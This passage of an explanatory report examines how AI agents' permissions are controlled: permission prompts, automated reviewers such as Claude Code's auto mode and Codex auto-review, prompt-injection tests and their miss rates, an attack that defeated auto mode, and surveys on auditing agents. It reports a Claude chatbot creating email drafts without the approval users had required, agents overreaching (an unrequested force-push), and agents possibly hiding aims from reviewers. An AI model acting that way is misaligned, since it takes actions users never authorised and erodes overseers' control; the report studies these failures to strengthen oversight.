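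Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there may be exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 takes effect in December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

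### Proposals from researchers

Since MCP leaves the details to hosts, users depend on what each developer has built. Michael and Roesner compared researchers' proposed designs with companies' products. Between April and early June 2026, they searched for systems in which each user can have a different policy, starting from well-known papers and following citations. They kept 21 of 30 candidates: eight peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and an open-source program without a paper. They excluded work that dealt only with standalone language models, applied the same policy to every user or described no concrete system.

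They classified the systems by how the user specifies a policy, how the system derives its internal rules from the policy, and how it enforces those rules while the agent works. The table lists the methods in their order, from least to most user control. Some systems use more than one method.

| Stage | Methods, with the number of systems that use each |
|---|---|
| Specifying the policy | No way for the user to specify one (5); plain language (6); security labels (3); a choice among fixed options (5); structured rules (2); any policy, including the user's own code (1) |
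| Deriving the internal rules | No derivation (1); a model predicts them from the request or its context (7); a model translates the user's policy (4); ordinary software translates it (2); the system uses the policy exactly as the user gave it (9) |
| Enforcing the rules | No mechanism (1); checks supplied by outside tools (1); a model judges compliance (3); a model writes new checking code for each request (3); a model writes checking code once, from the policy (1); ordinary software checks (12); the user judges in real time (3) |

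Security labels mark data and tools as private or public, so software can stop private data from reaching a public destination. The fixed options resemble phone permissions such as "Always", "Once" and "Never".

Permission prompts are the last method of enforcement, and only three of the 21 systems use them. Two of these, IsolateGPT and GAAP, turn each answer into a rule for later requests. The third, PRUDENTIA, asks the user on every request whether to override its default policy. (Other systems also turn to the user, but only after software has detected a violation.)

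Most of the researchers wanted to spare users this work. Twelve systems either let people write policies in plain language or predict what they would want. Eleven define policies in a formal language that software can check for errors or conflicts, and 12 enforce policies without relying on a model's judgment. No system fully achieves all three aims. Of the 12 that demand little from the user, five also enforce policies without a model's judgment, and two others have formal policies. Michael and Roesner think combining all three is technically feasible, since researchers have already combined them in pairs.

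The proposals are weakest at letting users change their minds. Only six clearly allow people to alter or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from a user's answers but provide no way to prevent or undo this learning. One careless answer could therefore leave a user with a lasting latent permission that they cannot remove.

### Five products in May and June 2026

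Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial products in late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser. They set up each in a clean environment with a new account. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, then assigned tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the access and checked whether it had ended.

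Every product except agent mode asked the user for approval at least some of the time. The ChatGPT chatbot asked before every action that its permission settings covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. They concluded that companies mostly offer a choice between frequent prompts and automatic decisions that users can barely see or control. Several of these products have changed since then.

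The Claude chatbot has three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Michael and Roesner found that under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. They saw in the browser's log that Claude had marked the request as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Users could prevent it only by blocking the tool completely.

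The draft was harmless, and the user had asked for one. But a model apparently inferred the permission. Yee would have left that inference to the operating system. Users who had chosen "Needs approval" had good reason to expect a prompt every time.

Anthropic seems to have responded to the problem. As of December 2026, its help page still lists the same three settings, but it also refers users to a way to make Claude ask before each use of a particular connector tool, in both chat and Cowork. A user who wants a prompt every time may need to do more than select "Needs approval".

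Once a user had let a Claude Cowork session read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke the permission inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when the user reopened them. The only permanent remedies they found were the operating system's own controls, where those exist, and uninstalling the app.

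On June 23, 2026, Anthropic added a way to delete Cowork sessions (Anthropic, 2026). Users can now remove an old session that has access to a folder, but they lose the session's history too. Anthropic's changelog up to that date lists no way to withdraw access to a single folder. In September, the company began making Cowork's features available in every Claude conversation.

ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. It opened Gmail there without the user's permission, which the ordinary chatbot needed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes protections including confirmation of high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. However, Michael and Roesner found no opportunity to approve or deny the agent's actions. OpenAI has since withdrawn agent mode and directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks.

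The finding about the ChatGPT chatbot is also out of date. By August 2026, OpenAI offered the settings described earlier, which let some users approve actions in advance. Constant prompts are therefore less of a problem, but users now have to trust OpenAI's assessment of which actions are low-risk.

Codex was the most open about automatic decisions. Its automated reviewer, a model that approves actions in the user's place, was off by default, and users could turn it on or off at any time. When on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not let it approve file edits while personally approving every email.

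### Consent to steps that nobody foresaw

Critics of permission prompts argue that single approvals are a poor fit for work with many steps. Consent is most meaningful when people know what they are agreeing to, but users can't foresee an agent's later steps when the agent starts work. If the agent asks about each step in turn, users may not see where the steps lead. Michael and Roesner likewise criticize systems that apply a single decision to all future circumstances.

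In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 30 experts and warn that having a person nominally "in the loop" is not enough. They argue that people who oversee an agent need the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow when something goes wrong. Agents make each of these harder to provide. The overseer may see only the final output when the mistake happened in an earlier tool call or in a task handed to another agent. Another company may hold the relevant logs, or the agent may work faster than a person can review.

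Defenders of prompts can reply that an agent could read and draft freely, and ask the user only before it does something consequential. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending messages, deleting files, changing who has access to something, making purchases and sharing sensitive personal information. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes agents that by default need a person's approval for actions that change data, although whoever builds the agent can change this default. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* page advertises that deleting anything needs the user's approval.

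Asking the user works well for actions that are easy to recognize and hard to undo. A prompt before a payment gives the user one clear decision when it matters, even if the agent's earlier steps were unpredictable. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and if a company decides for all its users, it brings back the uniform policy that prompts were supposed to avoid. Prompts also work less well when harm comes from a combination of steps. In the product inquiry example, searching for files looked harmless, and emailing an attachment was part of the job.

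Li and colleagues try to solve this by narrowing what each approval covers. Their system, ConLeash, sits between the host and its tool servers and describes every call by where its data comes from and goes, how sensitive that data is, and what effects the call has. When the agent asks to search for prices, the user can allow searches in the current file only or anywhere in the sales folder. The agent may then search within that limit without asking again, but a search of the home directory triggers a new prompt.

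Users can also set absolute rules, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data as it passes from one tool to the next, so in the example it would block the email even if the agent had first compressed the stolen file. It would not ask the user, because no approval can override an absolute rule.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls from 13 real tool servers. It let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that went beyond what the user had approved. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (about 96%). These results suggest that a host can ask far less often without letting standing rules cover everything a tool can do. In a study with 16 participants, people chose limited standing rules under ConLeash 3.5 times as often as they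 chose unlimited ones under ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. The study was small, however, and a preference for ConLeash doesn't show that participants understood the limits they chose.

Better prompts help users more than they help people who never see the prompts. An email thread may contain other people's phone numbers or medical news. When an agent asks its user whether to forward the thread, the user has a chance to consider those people, but they have not been asked for their consent.

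In some settings, the person giving the instructions should not have the final say. Michael and Roesner point to customer service agents, which serve many people with conflicting aims. If each customer could decide what the agent may do, one customer could use it against another. The company therefore has to set limits that no customer can waive.

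## The case for letting a model decide

Permission prompts protect only users who leave them on. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypassPermissions, the mode that skips most prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let it run any command beginning with the word "python". A Python program can do almost anything the user's account can, so this rule lets Codex take almost any action without a prompt.

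A developer can let a model decide instead of asking a person. One way is to trust the agent itself with broad access, because it has learned in training what not to do. Another is to have an automated reviewer check the agent's actions. Vendors usually do both, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Trusting a well-trained agent

Companies give employees broad access and rely on their judgment. An accountant can usually open far more files than today's work requires, without getting approval for each one. Trębacz and colleagues want people to be able to trust agents like Codex with the same permissions as employees. They wrote in April 2026 that this was not yet possible but might be as soon as late 2026.

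An agent also has more information about its task than most outside checks use. It has read the request, the files and the error messages, so it is well placed to judge whether a file is left over from its own work or is somebody's only copy. Relying on its judgment adds no delay, and nobody has to predict what the task will need.

A test from the summer of 2026 supports this view, at least for prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and Codex in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In each one, the agent came across a planted instruction while doing ordinary work. The company ran every scenario ten times and counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or a leak of private data.

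| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic presented the zero as a success for auto mode, its automated reviewer, but the result owes more to the Claude models' training. Without the reviewer, only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded, so it had almost nothing to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence for reviewers, since OpenAI's version prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

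The test has several limits. The attacks had been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks optimized against the newer models might succeed more often. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Running one scenario ten times also provides much less information than testing ten different attacks would.

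Trust in one agent also doesn't carry over to another. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares four coding agents, and most of the boundary crossings came from one of them, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model.

An agent that resists a stranger's instructions won't necessarily stay within the user's. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers optimize agents to complete tasks, which pushes the agents to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. They would therefore use a separate model whose only job is to decide whether an action should run.

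### Adding a reviewer

An automated reviewer doesn't suffer from approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many permission prompts. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session had lasted. An automated reviewer is also available at any hour. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning.

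Probably the most important argument is that a model reviewer gives impatient users an alternative to switching off every check. Engineers at Nuro hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. Before auto mode existed, one of its engineers had begun building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person.

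### Auto mode, step by step

Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans that August. It lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, whether in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) includes an example adapted from the company's own incidents. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects some whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

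The host first applies the user's own rules, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A rule that forbids the command blocks it, and a narrow rule that allows it usually lets it through. But while auto mode is on, the host suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as the one for Python.

The host then allows the agent to read files and to edit most files in the project folder without review. Version control records these edits, so people can inspect them later. The first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the folder, the host normally asks the user whether to keep allowing this. If the user agrees, later reads outside the folder need no approval.

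Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and most calls to tool servers. The command to delete the branches is one of these.

A model first acts as a fast filter, giving a yes-or-no answer on an action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage seldom runs.

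The reviewer checks the action against a block list, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. The block list includes destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using credentials the agent has searched for, and bypassing other people's review. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The user in the example didn't say which branches to delete and may have meant only those on the laptop, so the reviewer should block the command.

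The reviewer bases its decision on the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. The host removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as web pages, because they may contain injected instructions that the reviewer might obey.

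When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the explanations and results, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for or authorized. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Because the reviewer doesn't see results, it can't tell where a name came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", it may have looked up that name or invented it. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts that the host checks itself, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes and whether a repository is public.

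The agent itself reads every result, so a separate program scans results for injected instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. Sub-agents get extra checks because they would treat any task from the main agent as authorized. The reviewer examines the task before the sub-agent starts, each action while it works, and its whole history when it finishes.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the host notifies the agent, which should look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. In the example, it could ask the user which branches to delete. The user also sees a notification and can retry the blocked action by approving it manually. To keep an agent from trying variations until one gets through, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and permission prompts return until the user approves an action.

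The fallback is weaker when nobody is there to answer. In March, Anthropic ended unattended sessions that reached either limit. According to its later documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working.

### What auto mode misses

Anthropic's published error rates from March 2026 show what the slower stage adds and what it costs.

| Actions tested | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
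|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes almost all the mistaken blocks but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. That may be a reasonable trade-off for people who would otherwise skip every check, since frequent blocks might lead them to skip the checks again. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews each action carefully.

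The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine missed cases out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. Anthropic also collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward, so the sample excludes any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the code's history. The reviewer accepted the request as consent, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

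This is hard to fix because people rarely spell out everything they want. Requiring explicit consent for every detail would be as tiresome as permission prompts, but a reviewer that interprets requests broadly will sometimes approve things the user never considered. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Its newer rules partly avoid the problem by stating what consent must contain. For example, the user must have named both the source and the destination before the agent can put material from a sensitive file into a shared repository. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions that the reviewer should refuse even when the user requests them, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

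### Later tests

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and many other kinds of failure. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and its data. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared.

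Among these attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks matter more because Anthropic couldn't adjust the reviewer to fit them, and they suggest that the improvement was real.

The 7% comes from attacks that Apollo designed to find weaknesses, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the figure doesn't estimate failures in everyday use. It also doesn't replace the 17% from March, which came from real overreach. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a new rate for harmless actions blocked, so it is unclear whether the improvement led to more of them being blocked. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls the work a pilot, meant to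 develop a method for testing reviewers of this kind.

Within weeks of auto mode becoming the default, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported an attack found by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher known for work on prompt injection. Rehberger said the attack defeated auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked Claude's attempt.

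Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the agent had misjudged its environment and never followed an attacker's instruction. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the zero Trajectory Labs measured, but it shows that a good score against one kind of attack is little evidence of how an agent will handle another.

### Auto-review in Codex

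OpenAI's auto-review, an optional feature released in April 2026, sends Codex's approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. It applies only when Codex needs approval to go beyond its sandbox or to make certain calls to tool servers. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the feature changes only who reviews a request, not the limits of the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals. It stopped and asked the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

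Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's. It gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. This access lets it find out where a name came from, but also means that hostile text and the agent's arguments can reach it. The agent's current turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

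In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test also included deleting and tampering with data. OpenAI considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real cases.

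The reviewer also approved 99.1% of requests in a sample from OpenAI's own traffic, which OpenAI compared with users' approvals. This is good evidence that the reviewer seldom interrupts people, but weaker evidence that its decisions are right, since people approve some requests without understanding them.

### Conseca

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Google researchers Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose using the model earlier in the process. In their system, Conseca, a model writes a policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it. If Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might let it send mail only from her address, only to colleagues, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It would forbid deleting anything. Each rule comes with a short reason that a person can check, and a developer can have the user approve the policy before the agent starts.

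The model that writes the policy receives only the request and information that the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and folder names. It never reads the emails, so an attacker can't use one to change the policy. But it also can't foresee which actions the agent will need to take because of what an email says. If Alice tells her agent to do whatever her manager asked for in the latest email, the model has to write the policy without knowing what the manager asked for.

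Tsai and Bagdasarian tried a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks. On average, the agent completed 14 tasks without a policy, 12 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. With a fixed policy that prohibited all changes, it completed none. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward security messages. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small, with invented tasks and a single planted email.

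With Conseca, the model writes a policy before the agent has read anything hostile, and software then enforces it the same way every time. But strict enforcement does not fix a bad policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes the policy-writing model is safe, and that a compromised agent could look for harmful actions that the policy allows.

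### Objections to automated reviewers

Users often can't see why a reviewer made a decision. In most sessions, the only reason Claude Code gives the agent is the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier". The customer who posted *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high* on OpenAI's forum also wanted to know which model did the reviewing and whether it could be turned off. OpenAI has put its reviewer's policy in a public repository, and Claude Code prints its default rules on request. These published rules help people predict decisions in general, but they don't explain why a model applied a rule to one command and not to another.

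Users have some control. They can tell Claude Code "don't push", and the reviewer should block attempts to publish code until they lift the restriction. But Anthropic warns that the restriction can disappear when the host shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health told the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. In Codex, a user can authorize one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

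A more serious concern is that vendors review their own agents. Claude Code's reviewer is normally a Claude model, and the reviewer in Codex is another Codex agent. Models from one company may make the same mistakes, and hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer wouldn't correct those. The company also writes the rules and publishes most of the results. The tests involving Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs were an improvement, but Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test and worked with Apollo on the other.

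Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent deliberately hiding its aims could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where auto-review doesn't check its actions. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the agent's reasoning.

Like a permission prompt, a reviewer leaves most of the agent's access in place. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 599 things an agent might do, such as reading a file of credentials. Codex could do all 599 with full access and 597 with auto-review on. Of those 597, 279 required the reviewer's approval, and Codex could do the other 318 alone. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, turning on Conseca left the total unchanged in the ordinary modes but added a reviewer to almost every action. If the reviewer wrongly approves an action, the agent's effective authority is therefore nearly as large as it would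 be without a reviewer.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, Willison (2026) agreed that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers. He wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. After Rehberger's attack, he concluded that a sandbox was the only safe choice for anyone attackers might target.

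The vendors accept that model reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic argues that a reviewer can be useful without being flawless, but recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI advises users to combine auto-review with a well-designed sandbox. One customer, the software company Gusto, narrows its agents' permissions before auto mode reviews any action, and one of its engineers switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when working on production systems.

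## The case for showing people what an agent can reach

Permission prompts and automated reviewers check an agent's actions one at a time and leave most of its access in place. Supporters of access transparency want people to see that access, because nobody can limit, question or withdraw access they don't know about. The developer who chose the "repo" scope, for example, had little reason to look for a narrower one without knowing what "repo" allowed.

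Showing people what an agent can reach requires less rebuilding than removing ambient authority, because a company can list its agents' credentials without changing the services they give access to. It also leaves decisions to the people who are responsible for the results. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should trace back to a person, stay within what that person delegated and remain open to challenge afterward. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

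Disclosing what an agent can reach before it acts can prevent harm, but only if somebody reads the information and then narrows the agent's access or refuses a request. Disclosure afterwards can't make a leaked password secret again, but it can help people repair the damage, withdraw the access and work out who was responsible.

### Disclosure before an action

An inventory lists an organization's agents and what each can reach. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, chief executive of the security company Orchid, proposes recording five things about each agent: its owner and purpose, its tools, its credentials, its effective authority, and what it does while running. Katmor's example is an agent that helps new employees get started. It connects to the personnel, payroll and ticketing systems, among others, and each connection uses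 a token, a key, an account made for software or an account borrowed from an employee. Over time the agent gains permissions well beyond its original job. A company that has recorded the agent's purpose and behavior can compare them.

Effective authority is probably the hardest of the five to fill in. For Goel's development agent, someone would have to trace the release pipeline to its production credentials. An inventory of only the agent's own permissions would understate what the agent can reach.

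An inventory also covers only the agents that somebody has found. TechIntelPro reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 68% of respondents were highly confident in their ability to see their AI agents. Yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so several times.

A service can also warn people when they create a token or connect an application. Google's authorization screen tells users to make sure they trust the application. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) judged this warning insufficient. Some participants took Google's involvement as an endorsement, and one assumed an application "must be okay since it partnered with Google". Others had hardly thought about the screen because they saw it as just another pop-up.

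The effect of even a clear warning may not last. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which a 15-second delay between a simple privacy notice and the choice it concerned could undo the notice's effect. A user who reads a warning while creating a token may well have forgotten it by the time they give the token to an agent.

Permission prompts appear closer to the moment of action, but many show only a command or tool name. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that prompts also show whether the user could undo the action and how. Actions that are hard to reverse could then carry stronger warnings or need a second confirmation. The host would have to check whether each action is reversible, since a deleted file, for example, can be restored only if a backup exists. Prompts could also show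 people the facts that Claude Code already checks for its automated reviewer, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes. Salerno and colleagues did not test such prompts, so it is unclear how much they would improve people's decisions.

### Disclosure after an action

When an agent uses its user's login, the service records the agent's actions under the user's name. An investigator may not be able to tell whether an accountant or the accountant's agent changed a payment. A separate identity solves this by giving each agent its own account or credential, ideally linked to the person who started it. The company can also cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

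Many organizations don't give each agent its own limited access. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of security chiefs by a company that sells login systems, 21% of organizations used shared credentials or broad service accounts for their agents. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports figures on agents' visits to websites from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots. Of the agent sessions that the company considered legitimate, 97.7% carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented.

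Giving an agent a separate identity does not narrow its access or prove that a request was authorized. To establish authorization, an investigator needs a fuller record. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the chain of principals behind it, the operation, its target and details, the scope the user delegated, the session, and evidence of where the content behind the request came from. This evidence matters most after a prompt injection. If a log shows only that an agent emailed a file, nobody can tell whether the agent was following the user's request or instructions on a web page.

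The record also has to be kept where the agent cannot change it. An agent that runs shell commands under its user's account can usually change any log file the user can, so it is safer to keep the log on the service that receives the requests.

Lists of current grants let people remove access they do not want. Google's "Apps with access to your account" page shows users which outside applications are connected and lets them remove those connections. Without such a control, users can find unwanted access and be unable to remove it, as happened with folder permissions in Claude Cowork. Even with one, people may assume that deleting an application also revokes its access. Several participants in the study by Balash and colleagues had deleted an application from their phones and were surprised that it could still reach their Google accounts. Deleting a tool server from an agent's settings can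 also leave access in place, because the token stays valid at the service that issued it.

All of this takes time. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. But an agent can publish a private repository in seconds. Records are therefore most useful for actions that people can reverse, such as edits to files under version control, and for stopping an agent from repeating a mistake.

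### How many organizations can audit their agents

In autumn 2026, trade publications reported that only 49% of organizations could see and audit every action their AI agents took. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes the figure to a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. Illumio, which published the survey, sells software that limits which systems on a network can reach each other.

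The same respondents answered a vaguer question far more positively, with 84% claiming to have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems (Zorz, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 2026). A survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, another security vendor, found a similar gap. In that survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it (SecureWorld, *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 2026). General confidence is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked.

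Proving what happened is even harder. Stojan reports that in a February 2026 Arkose Labs survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident.

Netskope's *AI Security Report* (2026) states that 91% of organizations discover what an agent did only after it has done it. Even a good log records actions only after they happen, so the figure doesn't measure how many organizations have good records. It does suggest that few check actions in advance.

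The companies behind these surveys sell remedies for the problems the surveys describe, and sometimes help write the questions. Zenity, for example, financed another Cloud Security Alliance survey on AI agents and helped develop its questionnaire. The respondents were also describing their own organizations, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. But respondents had no obvious reason to make their employers look worse than they are, so it is plausible that around half of organizations lack a complete record.

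Better records might not lead to tighter limits. In Illumio's survey, 69% of respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% listed a defined set of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that organizations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

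### What practitioners know about their agents

Salerno and colleagues studied how people who build software understand their agents and decide what to allow. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 practitioners, mostly for 30 to 45 minutes each. Half worked in Sweden, 12 used Claude Code, and 14 used an AI assistant every day. They then turned recurring themes into a survey, recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and online forums, and kept 115 responses. They screened out respondents who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and the remaining 107 went on to the questions about permissions.

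The interviewees mostly based their understanding of an agent on what they could see, such as changed files, lists of commands and the reasoning it displayed. They were much less sure how it chose its actions, when it would ask for permission or where their data went. One said they understood only the output and "observable things". Another had no idea what sub-agents were doing or which instructions they had received.

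Survey respondents could choose more than one answer to most of the questions behind this table.

| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Believe they fully understand what their agent does | 73.0% |
| Review the agent's changes by hand | 73.9% |
| Check its reasoning, logs or sequence of steps | 67.0% |
| Have doubted that an agent was really doing what it claimed | 62.6% |
| Sometimes skip or shorten their review of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |
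| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |
| Want a lasting record or audit log | 57.9% |
| Want finer control over permissions or resources | 56.1% |
| Want to see what the agent has accessed | 45.8% |

The 73% may be too high, since almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The researchers point out that people usually overrate their understanding. About three-quarters of the respondents reviewed an agent's changes, but only about a quarter watched what it read. Reviewing changes would catch a bad edit, but would miss an agent that opened a file of passwords without changing it.

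This is more worrying because 61.7% of respondents said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information. But a coding agent that runs under its user's account can often read such information without asking, so some respondents may already have given their agents access they believe they would refuse. Salerno and colleagues did not check what the agents could reach, so the study can't show how common this is.

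For other permissions, respondents' answers depended on the circumstances. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, and 81.3% if it had clear limits. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. A majority (56.1%) would never give an agent full administrator rights, but only 23.4% would never let it delete anything.

### When more information did not help

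More information did not always make oversight easier. Several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. One said that following it closely turned a person from a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". In one case, the reasoning also disappeared as soon as the final answer arrived, and another interviewee found the history of operations difficult to check.

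People checked even less under deadlines. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. Others looked less closely once an agent had worked well a few times. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make important information easier to find instead of showing more. They suggest highlighting consequential actions, unexpected behavior and the resources an agent has used. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system that showed where the agent had been, and another wanted a permanent display of active permissions.

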